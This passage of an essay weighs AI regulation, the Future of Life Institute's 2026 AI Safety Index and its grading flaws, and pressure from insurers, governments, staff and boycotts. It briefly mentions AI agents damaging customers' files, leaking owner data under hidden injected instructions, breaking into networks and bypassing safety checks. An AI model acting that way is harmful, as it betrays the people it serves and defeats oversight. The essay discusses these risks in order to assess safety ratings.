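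Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some support. In October, a draft bill that the company had written for Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Either the company changed its mind or it asks for less in its lobbying than it promises in its essays.

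But a rule can help the companies that request it and still protect the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one alternative in Congress, a Senate draft reported in September that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, though it too would override state laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. One public affairs scholar told Stanton that the Democrats will try to regulate AI but that the administration will veto whatever they pass.

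### What the AI Safety Index measures

Ratings can be published without a law. The Future of Life Institute bases the July 2026 edition of its index on 37 indicators, but few of them concern the customer's own safety. The table sorts the indicators roughly by whom they protect.

| Mainly protects | Indicators | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | User privacy | 1 |
| Both the buyer and others | Four sets of safety benchmarks, handling of major incidents, rewards for finding security flaws, openness about a model's standing instructions and about its intended behavior | 8 |
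| Mainly others | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside review, safety frameworks, plans for existential safety, whistleblowing, military use, reports to governments, and others | 28 |

None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to whether an agent will damage its customers' files, so a business could read them all and still not know which coding agent to buy. The index also grades companies rather than products, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that its scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have very different safeguards against misuse, but their maker has one grade. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Fable 5 went on sale.

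The overall grade can hide a serious weakness. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, despite its D+ for existential safety. The overall scores are close to a simple average of the six areas. If they were exact averages, Anthropic could have scored zero for existential safety and still come first with about 2.44, ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. If a C overall required at least a C in every area, no company would have earned a C overall.

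Euro NCAP's combined rating worked partly because it set such minimums. It also included occupant protection, which customers already wanted. A combined AI grade could likewise combine reliability and privacy with safeguards against misuse, and set a minimum for each. A bank that wanted a top-rated agent for its own benefit would then also pay for safeguards that protect other people.

A combined grade might work less well for AI than for cars. A family can't crash-test a car, so it needs the star rating, but a bank can ignore an AI agent's combined grade and try the agent on its own work or look up a separate coding score. The combined grade would be most persuasive if it covered something buyers value but can't easily test, such as how well an agent resists hidden instructions to leak its owner's data.

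### Readers with more power than shoppers

The institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies and help policymakers tell real safety measures from empty promises. It doesn't count on customers changing suppliers.

So far the results are mixed. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose from D to D+. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law may explain those changes better than the grades do.

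A grade might have more effect if an insurer used it to set premiums. The insurer would need evidence that companies with low grades cause larger losses, and nobody has produced it for the index. It would also want the separate grades, because a company's whistleblowing policy may be a poor guide to the chance that its agent breaks into a stranger's network.

Regulators could inspect companies with low grades first, or require a minimum grade before release. Grades could also matter in court. If American judges ask what care was reasonable, a published comparison showing that two competitors used a safeguard would help a victim argue that the company being sued should have used it too.

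A government that buys an AI system also has to deal with attacks on its hospitals and fraud against its citizens, so it has a reason to care about some harms that would fall on other people if the buyer were a bank. It also buys enough to make a company change its product. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government department can use that power to demand fewer restrictions. A minimum grade written into purchasing law would be harder for one department to waive.

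Staff may be the readers developers least want to disappoint. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account flatters his company, but the mechanism is plausible. A researcher who goes elsewhere can be a far bigger loss to a developer than a customer who cancels a $20 subscription. Employees can also see faults that customers can't. Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and these may be more useful to someone considering a job than to someone choosing a chatbot.

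### What boycotts and norms can add

Amodei says customers and the media sometimes create the same pressure as recruits do. The ChatGPT boycott supports this claim, since OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract within days. The laboratory markets in Zurich and Shanghai also suggest that people buy more responsibly after discussing what is acceptable.

Both involved harm that people could easily see. People have much less to talk about when a model bypasses a safety check once in ten thousand responses. Laws on reporting incidents would help. Steven Cohen, the public affairs scholar whom Stanton interviewed, expects that disclosing errors would affect how companies behave and increase public demand for regulation.

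That demand may matter more than any lost sales, because a law has to pass only once, while a boycott requires millions of people to keep avoiding a product they like. According to another scholar in Stanton's article, voters in the 2026 midterm elections showed they were unhappy about AI, and Democrats seem to be taking this seriously.
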